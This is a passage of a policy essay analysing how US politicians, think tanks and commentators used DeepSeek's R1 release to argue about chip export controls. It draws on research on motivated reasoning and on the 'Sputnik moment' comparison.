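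Political donations explain less than critics might expect. Trump's inauguration fund took $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and several other technology companies, and Transformer lists Sacks's investments in Meta, Amazon and xAI. Yet three months later the administration stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China. It reversed that decision in July. Lutnick said the United States had offered to lift the control in exchange for easier access to Chinese rare-earth magnets, so the reversal was partly unrelated to R1. In January, The Washington Times (2025) reported, he had told senators that DeepSeek's conduct was "outrageous" and that it had stolen American technology. His position changed more than almost anyone's, but by July he was responsible for trade negotiations as well as export controls.

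Think tanks' funding raises a similar problem. Transformer points out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded RAND, which argued after R1 for closing gaps in the chip rules. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. A funder may influence researchers, or it may choose researchers who already agree with it, and readers can't tell which from the conclusions alone.

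A researcher's employer is a poor guide to their opinions. At CSIS, Gregory Allen wanted to keep the export controls and fix their gaps, while *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* presented R1 as contrary to what the controls were supposed to achieve. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Froman quoted two colleagues who had served under Biden. Doshi thought the facts might eventually justify stronger controls, while Michael Horowitz, who had worked in the Pentagon, said that controls generally just buy time.

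People's earlier positions therefore predict their conclusions about R1 best. Anyone who knew what these people wanted in December 2024 could have guessed most of what they would say about R1, whereas party alone would have wrongly put Cruz and Hawley on the same side of the dispute over chips. They are not a fair sample, however, because prominent people with well-known opinions are the least likely to change their minds in public.

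### What research on updating would predict

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wishes affect how they judge evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. They showed each student two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Students thought the study that supported their own view was better done. Both groups reported holding their original opinions more strongly afterwards.

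Philip Tetlock found something similar among experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked some of them in advance how likely an event would be if their own theory was right, and how likely if a rival theory was. Their answers determined how much they should change their minds once the outcome was known, but those whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than that. They tended to say that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, that it had nearly come true, or that it would come true later.

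Supporters of export controls used all three defences after R1. They said that the 2022 rule had a loophole, that DeepSeek would have struggled if Washington had closed it sooner, and that the 2023 rule needed more time. Such defences can be correct, and the loophole was real. Tetlock complained that experts used them to explain failures but seldom asked whether luck or a flawed test explained their successes.

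The House Select Committee on China's response to R1 shows this kind of uneven scrutiny. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), Moolenaar told Americans to be sceptical of DeepSeek's reported costs, as they should be of "any claims from China". In the accompanying letter, he and Krishnamoorthi accepted without question Liang's complaint about chip bans, although Liang had an interest in seeing them lifted. They also wrote that DeepSeek's model had made extensive use of the H20, the chip they wanted to restrict. But DeepSeek reported training the model on H800s, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H20 could have helped with at most R1's final stage.

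Later experiments give a less gloomy picture of how people respond to evidence. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the death-penalty study with a much larger group and ran similar ones on gun control and the minimum wage. They measured opinions directly instead of asking people how their views had changed. People on both sides generally moved a little in the direction of the evidence. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock found the same in a large collection of experiments. Opposed groups stayed far apart, but they moved the same way and by similar amounts. Continued disagreement is therefore weak evidence of bias, and movement in opposite directions after seeing the same facts would be better evidence.

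The reaction to R1 fits Coppock's pattern on how good Chinese AI was. Schumer said China was catching up, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said America had to "step up our game", as the R Street Institute reported. Thierer and Amodei also raised their estimates of Chinese developers. On what to do about it, the reaction looks more like that of Tetlock's experts, because hardly anyone dropped a policy they had supported. The fit is loose, since Coppock's subjects were members of the public in controlled experiments, while senators speak to voters and donors and may not say what they think.

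Keeping a policy can still be reasonable. Under the illustrative numbers used earlier, someone who saw a 50 percent chance that the controls were failing would raise it to only 57 percent after R1. If they would abandon the controls only at 75 percent, they should not change their vote. But evidence this weak can't justify the claim that R1 put the matter "beyond dispute".

If DeepSeek had never released R1 or anything else of note, many supporters of tighter controls would probably have said that the controls were working and should continue, and many opponents of regulation would still have wanted to repeal Biden's order. If so, they used R1 to promote policies they would have favored without it.

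### The "Sputnik moment"

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of Trump, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", according to FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025). The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had greatly alarmed the United States in 1957. Andreessen had an interest in the comparison. His firm had paid for a campaign in 2024 against a Californian AI safety bill, arguing that the bill would let China take the lead.

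The phrase appealed to people who wanted very different things. Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated it in the Senate on 27 January and said DeepSeek was precisely why he had made AI a priority. In a longer speech the next day, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he asked for new laws and public investment. He said DeepSeek had made its announcement the day before, which was when Nvidia's shares fell, but the announcement was in fact eight days old.

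The comparison with Sputnik is poor history. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, while DeepSeek matched a kind of model that OpenAI had already released. The first American satellite went up 119 days after Sputnik, and R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so if the comparison holds at all, DeepSeek was in the American position. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* accordingly denied that R1 was a turning point.

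Some news outlets questioned the "Sputnik" label. The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment* rejected it outright. *America’s Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’?*, in the conservative National Review, suggested that the real story might be smuggling. That suspicion was closer to Warren's complaint about enforcement than to Sacks's complaint about regulation.

The label also led people to expect a large public effort. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and begun paying for more science and language teaching, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had more than tripled. No comparable public effort followed R1. In late January 2025, Mintz saw no sign that Congress would speed up AI legislation. In April, FDD's *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025) urged Congress to reverse cuts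 to the National Science Foundation. The $500 billion Stargate project for new data centres was private, and its backers had announced it before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

Sputnik also encouraged a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy used this "missile gap" against the Republicans in the 1960 election, and satellite photographs later showed that the United States had been ahead. A rival's visible success can make its overall strength look greater than it is, and the party out of power has a reason to encourage the mistake.

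### What the readings were used for

Politicians agreed most readily on keeping DeepSeek off government devices. NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found that members of both parties were alarmed but disagreed about the remedy. It also reported that federal agencies and congressional offices were already forbidding staff to use the app. Texas, under a Republican governor, banned it from state devices on 31 January 2025, and New York, under a Democrat, did so ten days later. These bans responded to the security concern that DeepSeek stores users' data in China. That concern did not depend on how good R1 was or which chips had trained it.

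Bills in Congress varied much more in ambition:

- **Hawley's bill of January 2025** would have stopped Americans from importing Chinese AI technology, exporting their own to China or doing AI research with Chinese companies. Hawley said he wanted to cut China off "from American ingenuity", according to MeriTalk.
- **The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act**, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in February 2025, applied only to federal employees' equipment.
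- **The No Adversarial AI Act**, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi supported that June, would have kept federal agencies from using AI made in China and other rival countries.

Congress put a narrower ban into the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research. In their January 2025 letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked for a federal purchasing ban with similar exceptions, so they got part of what they wanted within a year.

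Measures that would have hurt American companies or the administration had less success. The restriction on H20 sales lasted three months. In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the more powerful H200. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*, Schumer accused him of selling out America. Moolenaar kept pressing for restrictions, but his argument shifted from how DeepSeek trained R1 to the Chinese military's reported use of its models. In January 2026 he cited reports that the military was using them in hospitals and in planning for mobilisation, according to the House Select Committee on China.

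DeepSeek was also still off the Entity List as of June 2026. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that month that a committee of officials from several departments had approved adding the company in 2025. An American official had accused DeepSeek of supporting the Chinese military and of using shell companies to seek restricted chips. According to two people familiar with the matter, the Commerce Department had not published the listings of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The department had added no company to the list since October 2025, the longest pause in over a decade.

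Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had sought to avoid new Chinese listings since late 2025. Reuters' *Democratic senator urges Trump Commerce nominee to take hard line on China* (2025) reported that Warren had cited DeepSeek in urging him to take a hard line before he took office. A listing would have affected advanced chips less than other American technology, since those chips already needed a licence for China.
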